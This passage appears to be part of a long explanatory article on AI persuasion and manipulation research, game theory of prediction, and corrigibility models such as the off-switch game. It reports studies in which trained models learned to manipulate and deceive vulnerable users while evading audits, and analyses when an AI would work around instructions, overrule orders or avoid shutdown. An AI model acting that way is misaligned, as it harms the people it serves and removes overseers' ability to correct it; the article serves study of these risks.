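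TecnoAndroid also argues that following a sound argument isn't the same as giving up intellectual independence. On that view, the experiment measured persuasion. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues also supports this, because the assistant gave relevant reasons and did not distort the data. A definition based on covert steering towards a hidden objective would count it as manipulation. The analysts were unaware of part of what was happening. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated arguments the assistant had made, but only 15% credited it. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the assistant's, but Obozrevatel reports that the assistant had influenced them about as much as it had the others.

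The design favoured a large effect because Anthropic's researchers had deliberately strengthened the assistant's leanings. The study also covered only one task, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases*. An analyst loses little by accepting the assistant's suggestion when both options are reasonable, so the result doesn't show that experts would accept a bad one. Another 11 analysts chose to work without an AI, and six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the assistant. But the 11 were also less experienced, so the comparison doesn't show that the assistant prevented errors.

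The manager faces choices like these whenever she decides whether a safety finding is serious. If the assistant writes the summary she reads first, it could argue for the milder of two defensible ratings each time. It wouldn't need to know anything about her, because a coin flip decided which side the assistant argued for in Anthropic's experiment.

### Does it help to know the person?

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) tested whether personal information about people makes an AI better at persuading them. In the experiment, 900 people debated either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4, and some of the opponents received facts about them such as their age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it had no statistically significant lead over humans.

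A much larger experiment, published by Hackenburg and other colleagues in 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, found that tailoring a model's answers to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference. Simon says that more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed several hundred political issues with 19 language models. The conversations shifted people's attitudes by around 10 points out of 100. Training a model specifically to persuade made it more effective, and so did telling it to pack its answers with facts.

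Akbulut and colleagues note a similar conflict with a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and others, in which messages an AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. They suggest the studies may disagree partly because they define and carry out personalisation differently.

Differences in how much an AI can write may matter too. Suppose there are two good arguments for a policy. Half of the population would move 10 points on hearing the first and 6 on hearing the second, and for the other half it is the other way round. An AI with room for only one argument gets 8 points on average by choosing at random, and 10 if it always knows which half a person belongs to. If it guesses right only 56% of the time, a rate in line with the digital twins' results, it gets:

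0.56 × 10 + 0.44 × 6 = 8.24

The personal information would then add about a quarter of a point. An AI with more room could make both arguments and let each person respond to the one they find convincing. If only the better argument counts, making both gives 10 points without any personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why more claims persuade more people. It would also explain why tailoring helped with Matz's messages but made little difference in long conversations full of facts.

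The example also shows what better information could achieve. Demographic facts added little to the digital twins' information about individuals, so an AI can do little tailoring with such facts. None of the personalisation experiments described here compared an AI given a record of someone's contradictions, or an inferred motive, with an AI that lacked this information. The experiments show that AI can be very persuasive without information about a person's motive, but they can't rule out that a motive would be more useful than their age and political party.

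In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for groups of people whom the AI persuaded no better than humans did. They divided participants in 14 ways, producing 49 groups, and the AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45. Its lead was larger among people who initially knew less about the issue or agreed less with the proposal. There is less to gain from choosing targets carefully when a method works on nearly everyone.

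Some people may still be easier to manipulate than others. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful financial option. The links with unemployment and trust in AI were weaker and could have been due to chance. The experiment split 233 people between two kinds of problem and three assistants, so even the self-esteem finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

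The closest work to the argument about motives is *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026). It warns that an AI can steer people by fitting its explanations to the criteria they use to decide, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible. If the assistant had learned that the manager always asks whether a flaw exposes customer data, it could steer her by falsely saying that this one does not. Yang and colleagues think such manipulation is technically feasible, but note a lack of quantitative evidence on how much a closer fit changes decisions.

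She might also reveal her criteria by objecting. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When the consultants challenged an AI's analysis, the models piled on appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering, even when the analysis was wrong. This finding doesn't show how many consultants gave in. But a model that answers whatever objection a person raises is already tailoring its case to that person, even without a profile.

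### Learning whom to manipulate

An AI can also learn to single out susceptible people without anyone telling it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on conversations with simulated users, with the users' approval as the reward. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

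Some invented numbers show why rarity gave the vulnerable users no protection. Suppose a manipulative reply raises the rating by 1 point with a vulnerable user and lowers it by 1 point with anyone else. A model that treated everyone alike would lose by manipulating:

0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96 points per conversation

A model that could tell the two groups apart would manipulate only the vulnerable users. It would gain an average of 0.02 points per conversation and lose nothing. The gain is small, but training keeps reinforcing this behavior unless something else in the reward offsets it.

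This also makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, an auditor who read 100 conversations at random would have a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing none of them. If the developer's testers were all hard to manipulate, they might never see a problem. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and having another model filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

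The users were simulated, and their vulnerability showed in the conversation text, whereas real people may give fewer clues. The models were also small by current standards, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce rather than how today's assistants behave.

Knowing the person may therefore help an AI more with manipulation than with persuasion by facts. Extra facts seem to move most people in the same direction, so an AI gains little by withholding them from particular people. But a guilt trip or a false promise may work on one person and put off another, so it helps to know how each is likely to react. This is a guess from separate results, because no experiment described here directly compares how much personal knowledge helps with each.

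Williams's models also needed only to link signs in the conversation to replies that earned approval, not to explain why someone was vulnerable. For the manager, a phrase like "I can't face another delay" might be enough of a sign.

### Outside the experiment

In most of these studies, the researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign would first have to get people's attention, the obstacle that Simon stresses. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI would cost between $48 and $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI does not eliminate.

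Hackenburg and colleagues share much of this caution. They note that messages usually differ far more in how often people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness. People might also learn to dismiss arguments from an AI, although labelling messages as AI-generated has not so far made them less persuasive.

Attention is less of an obstacle for an AI that people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment typically worked with their assistant for about an hour because it was helping them with a job. The manager's assistant has her attention for the same reason, so Simon's objection applies more to a political campaign than to a tool at work.

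His other point is that people rarely abandon a view they already hold. But in the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The change mostly didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

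This supports Simon when an influencer needs people to stay convinced, as in a long election campaign. It matters less for a one-time decision. The manager only has to agree until she signs, and the release may have reached customers by the time her doubts return. An assistant that talks to her every day could also repeat its case before the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

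Evidence from ordinary use suggests that serious harm is rare in any one conversation. *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic and University of Toronto researchers, examined more than 1.5 million anonymised conversations with Claude. According to Tech Digest, about one in 1,300 (roughly 1,150 conversations) showed signs that the user's picture of reality had become distorted, and about one in 6,000 (roughly 250) suggested that Claude had nudged the user into a decision that conflicted with the user's own values. The researchers looked for signs in the text, so they could miss users who acted on bad advice later, or count some who never acted on it. Most of these conversations presumably involved no hidden aim, so the rates are a poor guide to what an assistant with secret instructions would achieve.

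## When does being predictable put someone at a disadvantage?

If the manager and a colleague want to have lunch together but can't reach each other, it helps if he can guess where she will go. But if she makes surprise inspections of a team that cuts corners, the inspections are useless if the team can predict them. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people choose, explains when others can use a good forecast of someone against that person.

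### A game that rewards only prediction

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal their coins at the same time. If the coins match, the predictor wins a penny from his opponent. If they differ, he pays her a penny. The game is zero-sum, which means that one player's gain is always the other's loss. A predictor who guesses her choice correctly with probability q gains, on average per round:

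q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

The predictor gains 0.10 pennies a round on average if he predicts the other player's choice correctly 55% of the time, and 0.40 if he is right 70% of the time. Unlike the standard money pump, this only requires her to have a habit, not contradictory preferences.

She can reduce his gain to zero by tossing her coin instead of choosing. Any guess he makes then has a 50% chance of being right, however much he knows about her, unless he can see or influence the toss.

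In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a similar protection exists in every zero-sum game with two players and a limited number of options. According to his minimax theorem, each such game has a value, an average result that the first player can secure and the second can prevent the first from exceeding. To do so, each player may have to choose at random, with the right probability for each option. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows those probabilities.

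Under the theorem, a careful player will do no worse than the value on average, but the value may itself be a bad result. Playing safe also means giving up possible gains against a weak opponent. Someone who tosses a coin in matching pennies will break even on average, even if the other player has habits she could have exploited.

### How well do people randomise?

A player without a coin has to make up a random sequence, and people are bad at this. In a 1972 review of experiments, the psychologist Willem Wagenaar found that they usually switch between options too often. Suppose a player shows heads exactly half the time but switches after 60% of rounds. A predictor who always expects a switch is still right 60% of the time and gains 0.20 a round on average.

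Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, designed a machine to exploit such habits. He described it in a 1953 memo, which Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes at length. A player moved a lever left or right, and the machine scored a point if it had predicted the direction. It tracked whether he had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had changed direction between them, which gives eight possible situations. For each situation, it recorded whether he then changed direction. If he had repeated a pattern, it predicted that he would follow it again, and otherwise it chose at random. The machine had no representation of the player's motives. A player who knew the rule could exploit it by building up a pattern and then breaking it.

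Rock-paper-scissors gives people three options to randomise over instead of two. In *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, participants played rock too often, as people had in earlier experiments. But in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, participants as a group played fairly close to randomly when their opponent had no pattern to exploit, apart from a small preference for rock.

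In *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (2025), Arai, Jacob and colleagues measured how much these habits hurt players against a program that learns. The program used each side's last two moves to predict the person's next move, and updated itself after every round. After the researchers removed people who seemed inattentive, 298 players remained, each of whom had completed all 300 rounds. They averaged 15.4 more losses than wins, or 0.05 per round. A predictor in matching pennies would get the same advantage by being right about 52.6% of the time.

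The players' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28.1, about twice what luck alone would produce. If the scores followed a normal distribution, roughly three in ten players beat the program. Arai and colleagues think people mimic randomness by abruptly changing the rule they follow. These changes coincided with a sharp recovery in players' results, because what the program had just learned about them was out of date. But the program was tiny by current standards, so a better one might adapt faster.

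### Language models as opponents

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models and 411 people played rock-paper-scissors against the same 15 simple bots. The models played 300-round games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against bots with fixed habits, mainly because they spotted the patterns sooner. People eventually reached a similar win rate. Against the most complex of these bots, neither people nor models did much better than chance.

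To find out why the models did better, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves computer programs, to search for short programs that predicted each player's moves. The best simple program for humans counted how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also used the opponent's previous move. If an opponent cycles from rock to paper to scissors, each move appears a third of the time, so the counts don't help a player predict the next move, but tracking which move follows which does. These programs are only hypotheses about how the players choose, and the one for humans describes an average player.

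*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether players adapt to opponents who reason about them. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. People and models played the employee against an algorithm that anticipated how its own moves would affect them. GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 human players. The older GPT-4.1 scored much lower, averaging 18.5. Its average rose to 27.8, close to the human level, when it was told to predict the employer's choice before making its own. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to increasingly sophisticated algorithms better than the 184 human players did.

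In these two studies, some 2025 models could find patterns in an opponent's choices at least as well as people could. But all the opponents were algorithms, so the results don't show how much the models would win from a person trying to be unpredictable. If that person chose by tossing a coin, even a perfect pattern-finder would gain nothing.

### When predictability helps

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two of them couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The only advantage of these choices is that other people are likely to expect them. These people want to be found, and choosing at random would make that less likely.

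Many situations combine shared and conflicting interests. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can gain in a single round by betraying the other, but both do better over time if they keep cooperating. Each therefore needs some idea of what the other will do next. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing this game with GPT-5.2, treats it as well established that communication substantially increases cooperation between humans.

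Schelling also argued that predictability can be an advantage in a conflict. Suppose engineers need two days to fix a safety finding but lose ten days of work if their manager refuses the release. If they think the manager will refuse with probability r, they expect to lose 10r days by leaving the finding unresolved, so fixing it saves time on average when r is above 20%. If they can predict that the manager refuses only 5% of unsafe releases near a deadline, they will leave findings unresolved. A manager who always refuses is even easier to predict, but the engineers will fix the findings and the manager will rarely have to refuse.

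This works only if the engineers believe her. If refusing would also hurt her, they might expect her to give in, so she would have to make it hard for herself to do that, perhaps by handing her veto to someone else.

### Plans that work even when the opponent knows them

Some plans work just as well when other people know them in advance. One example is a dominant strategy, which does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other players do. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, someone who values a painting at $100 has a dominant strategy of bidding $100. Bidding $90 wouldn't lower the price she paid if she won, but it would lose her the painting if someone else bid $95. Even if she announces her $100 bid in advance, no rival can make her wish she had bid something else.

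A rival who knows her bid could still hurt her by bidding $99 out of spite. She would then gain $1 instead of the $20 she would have made if the next-highest bid had been $80. Her strategy is dominant, so she has no better choice, but that doesn't guarantee a good result.

Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure even if the enemy knows how they work, a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. The design of AES, a widely used cipher, is public, and only the key is secret. The smallest version has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and nobody has published a shortcut that makes the search practical. This protection depends on a machine choosing the key at random. A password that a person makes up is much weaker because people choose in predictable patterns,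 which is also why they lose at matching pennies.

The manager's inspections could work the same way. If a team produces five builds a week and she has time to inspect one, she can pick it at random and tell everyone she does. A team that cuts corners on one build then has a 20% chance of getting caught. Knowing her method doesn't reduce that chance, as long as the team doesn't know which build she'll inspect when it decides which one to neglect.

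### Losing without being predicted

Unpredictable people can also lose. Someone who picks her chess moves at random is as unpredictable as a player can be, and any competent opponent will beat her. He doesn't need to predict her next move, because he can find a good reply to whatever she plays.

Shannon's *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950) explains how a computer could play using a good model of chess but no model of its particular opponent. The program looks several moves ahead and scores the resulting positions, mostly by counting pieces, with a queen worth nine pawns and a rook worth five. It then chooses the move with the best result, assuming that the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the program. If the opponent plays something weaker, the program ends up in a better position than it had calculated.

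How much unpredictability protects someone depends on whether their situation is more like matching pennies or chess. In matching pennies, neither option is better until the opponent chooses, so a player can gain an advantage only by predicting the opponent. In chess, some moves are much better than others, and a player who finds them more reliably will usually win, even if the opponent is unpredictable.

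### Holmes, Moriarty and the endless guess

Some people think a person could defeat any forecast by working it out and doing something else. The economist Oskar Morgenstern examined this idea in *Wirtschaftsprognose*, his 1928 book on economic forecasting. He used the story of Sherlock Holmes, who flees London by train for Dover and the Continent with his enemy Moriarty in pursuit. Holmes expects Moriarty to go straight to Dover, so he gets off earlier, at Canterbury. But if Moriarty had foreseen this, he would have stopped at Canterbury, and if Holmes had foreseen that, he would have gone on to Dover. The reasoning never ends, so neither can settle on a forecast of an equally clever opponent.

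Von Neumann and Morgenstern offered a solution in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They gave each outcome a number for how good it was for Moriarty:

| | Holmes goes on to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gets 100 if he catches Holmes, −50 if Holmes reaches the Continent, and 0 otherwise. Holmes's best strategy is to go on to Dover with probability 0.4. Moriarty then expects 0.4 × 100 = 40 from going to Dover, and 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 100 = 40 from stopping at Canterbury, so knowing Holmes's probabilities doesn't help him. Moriarty's best strategy is to go to Dover with probability 0.6. If both play this way, Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time.

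Randomising thus ends the chain of guesses but leaves Holmes in serious danger, because the situation favours Moriarty. Holmes would be safer with more places to get off. Scriven (1965) illustrates this with a Cold War example in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. An attacker chooses between two cities, and the defender has a 75% chance of stopping the attack if he has put all his missiles in the right one. He has a 50% chance of guessing the right city, so his overall chance of stopping the attack is 37.5%. With five possible targets, it falls to 15%.

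### Can a person make prediction impossible?

Scriven, a philosopher, wanted to prove something stronger than that people can randomise. He considered a chooser who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option she gets, and called such a person contrapredictive. She also knows all the information the predictor is using and has time to work out what it implies. His argument goes like this:

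1. Suppose the predictor's information is true and implies that she will choose A.
2. She has the same information, so she works out that it implies A.
3. She wants to prove the predictor wrong and is free to choose, so she picks something else.
4. The information therefore implied something false, which true information can't do.

So no true information of this kind can imply what she will choose. Scriven concluded that the predictor can't make a well-founded prediction, even one he keeps to himself. He may still be able to explain her choice after she has acted, so Scriven saw no conflict with the idea that everything has a cause.

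Expecting her to do the opposite of what his information implies may not help the predictor, because she could work that out too and choose against the revised forecast. If she has more than two options, he also can't infer much about what she will do from knowing that she won't choose A.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's proof relies on an unstated assumption that both people can have enough time to finish their calculations. The time each needs depends on how much calculating the other does. Suppose the predictor needs ten more steps than the person he is predicting takes, because he has to work through all her reasoning, and she needs ten more than he takes, for the same reason. If he has 1,000 steps and she has 900, he finishes and she doesn't, so she never learns the forecast and can't deliberately violate it. If she has 1,100,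 he runs out of time and has to guess. They can't both finish, however many steps they have, because each would need ten more than the other.

Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that the predictor and the person trying to escape prediction can both finish their calculations. Without that assumption, Scriven's argument shows only that for any given predictor, there could be a person who escapes, and it is equally true that for any given person, there could be a predictor who succeeds. Unlimited time doesn't fix the proof, because the two would then go on calculating forever.

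If Lewis and Richardson are right, the result depends on who can calculate more, which would put a person at a disadvantage against a much more capable AI. She could still toss a coin, which requires no calculation. But they point out that this makes her only as unpredictable as the coin, so it doesn't support Scriven's claim that people are unpredictable in a special way.

### Why secret predictions escape

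Even if Scriven's proof is sound, it applies only when the chooser knows what the predictor knows. If the forecast is sealed in an envelope, she might still reconstruct it from information they share and choose differently. But if it relies on data she hasn't seen or a method she can't reproduce, she can't work out which choice would prove it wrong, so it can be correct.

An AI's forecast of the manager could meet that condition easily. She may have forgotten most of the decisions in her log, and she can't run a large language model in her head. Scriven answers that she could hire her own observers or find another predictor that matches the first. In practice, she could ask a second AI to forecast her decision from the same records, which would work only as long as its forecasts matched those of the first AI.

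She would also need a reason to prove the forecast wrong. If an AI predicts that she will refuse a dangerous release, she has no reason to approve it just to make the prediction fail. Suppose refusing is worth 10 more to her than approving. Tossing a coin would make her choice unpredictable, but she would lose 5 on average. That is worthwhile only if someone could use the forecast to make her lose more than 5. She loses little by choosing at random which build to inspect, because the builds are about equally good choices, but tossing a coin is a bad way to decide whether to release one.

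People's reactions are less likely to make a forecast wrong when it is about a group. The economist Herbert Simon showed that, under some conditions, a pollster can publish a forecast of a vote that stays correct after voters react to it. Scriven replied with cases in which no public forecast can be right. Suppose 52 of 100 voters support a candidate, but five of them will switch to her rival if a pollster publicly forecasts that she will win. She would then lose with 47 votes. If the pollster instead forecasts that she will lose, she wins with 52. The pollster can still make a correct forecast by keeping it private.

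Scriven also argued that a predictor with hidden data should wait to use it until there is a very large gain to make. Acting on a forecast may reveal that the predictor knows more than the opponent thought, and the opponent can then correct that estimate or start randomising. If Scriven is right, the fact that an AI has never exploited its forecasts of someone is only weak evidence that it couldn't.

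## Could an AI see through human instructions and plans and work around them?

An assistant has to predict what a person wants every time it interprets an instruction. Suppose the manager tells her assistant to get every release out on its date. When she wrote that, the unresolved problems were all trivial, like a misaligned button. Then a release arrives with a flaw that may expose some customers' data. An assistant that followed her words literally would send it out, but a better one would realise she hadn't been thinking of flaws like this and ask her. But an assistant that can tell what she meant may also notice where her wording doesn't guarantee that, and it could use those gaps to get around her.

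### Instructions as evidence

People look past the literal words in ordinary speech too. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to AI by treating the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it.

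In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She thinks only of grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't account for lava. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the reward function literally, it may drive straight through it.

Their method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in the situations they have in mind:

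P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β·V)

V is the value, under the true reward function, of the behaviour that the written one produces in those situations. β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. If those situations contain no lava, V is the same whether Alice hates lava or doesn't mind it. She would have been equally likely to write this reward function either way, so it gives the robot no evidence about how she feels about lava.

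For the same reason, the manager's instruction gives her assistant no evidence about data leaks. Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that she would still want this release sent out, which would be worth 1 to her, and a 20% chance that she would consider it a serious mistake, worth −3. Holding the release is worth 0. Sending it is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so an assistant that maximised the average would send it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their robot plan for the worst plausible reward function. An assistant that did the same would hold the release, since sending it could be worth −3.

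In simulations on maps with about 5% lava, robots that used this method entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. They avoided it reliably when they could identify each type of ground directly, but had more trouble when they relied on a classifier trained without examples of lava. The designers were also simulated, and their errors had no systematic bias, unlike many human errors.

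A robot this cautious also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. Designers can also make the job easier from the start by writing a separate reward function for each environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes software that combines these functions as evidence of what the designer wants. Similarly, the manager could give one instruction for cosmetic flaws and another for data leaks.

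### Should an assistant ever overrule an order?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that blind obedience has drawbacks. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. In the paper's model, a person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order, and a robot shares her goals but has to infer them from her orders. The paper proves that a robot that makes the best possible inference does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and does better unless her orders are always right.

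Suppose the manager decides three times whether to hold releases with the same kind of flaw, the right answer is the same each time, and she gets it right 80% of the time. An assistant that follows her third order is right 80% of the time. One that follows the majority of her three orders is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), but it has to overrule her when her third order contradicts the other two.

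The advantage disappears if the assistant has the wrong model of what she cares about. Perhaps the third release was for a hospital, and she had good reason to be stricter. An assistant whose model left out the type of customer would mistake her exception for a slip. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out something the person cared about obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. When the models included irrelevant details instead, the robots obeyed more than necessary but still did well in the end.

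Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience for now. They also tested a robot that obeyed the first ten orders while checking whether its model could account for them, and kept obeying if the model couldn't. Developers of language models face a similar choice, since Claude and GPT-5.4 gave different weight to people's written instructions when those instructions conflicted with the people's past choices.

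An assistant can also decline an instruction and offer another way to achieve the person's purpose. In a scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it, and one possible response is to refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. The robot can suggest this only if it understands that the supervisor wants the crate moved. A robot with a different aim could use the same understanding to technically satisfy the order while defeating its purpose.

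### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would let a person switch it off. A system with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, because it usually can't achieve the objective once it is off. The paper considers a system that instead tries to achieve whatever the person values but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

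Suppose the action is worth +1 to her with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the system asks, and she makes the wrong decision with probability e, she approves a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Asking is then worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

If she never errs, asking is worth 0.6, three times as much as acting at once, because she stops every bad action and no good ones. Asking is still better if 0.6 − e is more than 0.2, so e must be below 0.4. That limit is the system's own chance of being wrong if it acts, so it should ask as long as she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

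A more confident system has less reason to ask. The last column of the table uses a calculation explained below.

| System's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking | Asking pays while her error rate is below | At that error rate, she contradicts herself in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 − e | 40% | 48% of repeated cases |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 − e | 20% | 32% |
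| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 − e | 5% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 − e | 1% | 2% |

A completely certain system would have no reason to ask anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for several models of human error. A system is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

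Whether a system should ask a person before acting depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. Suppose the system thinks an action has a 95% chance of being worth +1 and a 5% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, and asking is worth 0.95 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × e, where e is the person's error rate. Asking is better if that rate is below about 34%, compared with 5% if the bad outcome were worth only −1. Even a confident system should therefore consult an unreliable person if a mistake could be serious enough.

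Developers can't solve the problem by making a system doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a system that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many options.

An assistant that can predict the person also has less reason to ask her. If it could forecast the manager's answer perfectly, acting on the forecast would earn the same 0.6 − e as asking, and if waiting for her answer reduced the payoff even slightly, asking would be the worse choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limitation. In their game, the system can learn what the person values only from her decision. If it had other ways to find out, it might have a reason to take the decision away from her.

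### How contradictions reduce deference

The system has to estimate e somehow, and contradictions are one source of evidence. Suppose the manager sees the same case twice and errs independently each time with probability e. She contradicts herself if she is right once and wrong once, which happens with probability:

2 × e × (1 − e)

If a person contradicts herself in 32% of repeated cases, the system can infer that she errs 20% of the time, assuming that she is right more often than wrong. It should still ask her when it is only 60% sure that an action is right, but not when it is 95% sure and wrongly acting would be as bad as wrongly holding back.

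Participants in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study contradicted themselves 6% to 20% of the time. If every change was a slip, their error rates would be about 3% to 11%. A system that was 60% sure should defer to people like that. A system that was 95% sure would have a reason to defer if their error rate was 3%, but not if it was 11%.

Human inconsistency could therefore weaken people's control over a well-meaning AI. The AI would only have to conclude that their judgment is unreliable, without inferring any hidden motive.

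That conclusion could easily be wrong. An assistant that ignored the release date would count the manager's different decisions in March and June as an error, overestimate e and ask her too rarely. It could also underestimate e, because someone who makes the same error every time never contradicts herself. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't tell mistakes from preferences by behaviour alone, so any estimate of e depends on assumptions about what she wants.

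### When the system has the wrong goal

The system in the off-switch game defers to the person because it shares the person's goals. Researchers call this kind of setting an assistance game. In the standard version, a human and a robot have the same utility function, but only the human knows it (*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, 2025). The approach has moved beyond very small examples. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that helps people in the video game Minecraft, in an environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. But *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting an AI to try to optimise a human's utility function is a difficult open problem.

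In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that a single programming error can remove an AI's reason to defer to a person. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, but only the person knows which. In 10% of systems, a sign error makes the AI treat the risky action as worth either 2 or 54.

A faulty system could use the human's shutdown order to work out which case it is in, but it ignores her because the risky action looks better in both cases. She loses 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average, which is more than the 2 she could gain at best. If the developers hard-code the system to obey shutdown orders, she can get 0.9 on average. But Carey shows that this protection can fail if the system can avoid the situations in which the order works.

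A system with the right goal may also refuse to defer if it knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) finds that the best strategy sometimes involves avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. Allowing limited communication can make the system defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game system will obey shutdown requests if certain conditions hold, including that the person never makes an unnecessary request and that the system knows what she has observed. A tired manager could request an unnecessary shutdown, and the system could be unaware that she has read only half the findings.

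A system with other goals has no reason to value the manager's judgment. Suppose the scheduling assistant's only goal is on-time releases, and each one is worth 1, whether or not it is safe. If the assistant acts without asking, it gets 1. If it asks a manager who never errs, she approves 60% of the releases, so it gets 0.6 on average. Her error rate matters to the assistant only because it affects how often she approves.

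The assistant might still have other reasons to ask. If acting without her carried a 25% chance that the company would find out and take two later releases away from it, the expected loss would be 0.5. Acting alone would then be worth 0.5, and asking would be better. But the assistant would be deferring because of the company's checks, and would stop if it thought the checks no longer worked.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes a more general version of this argument. If a system treats its goal as settled and sees no value in human correction, then for almost any goal, the possibility of a veto lowers its expected success. This can be true even of a system that cares about human welfare. It would defeat its own goal by harming people, but not necessarily by making them less likely to use their veto. Clark accepts that the argument shows an incentive and doesn't predict what any system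 will do, and that researchers disagree about how common such systems are.

### Would a capable AI notice anyway?

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares base their claim that a capable AI would notice falsehoods and ways around its overseers on roughly these premises:

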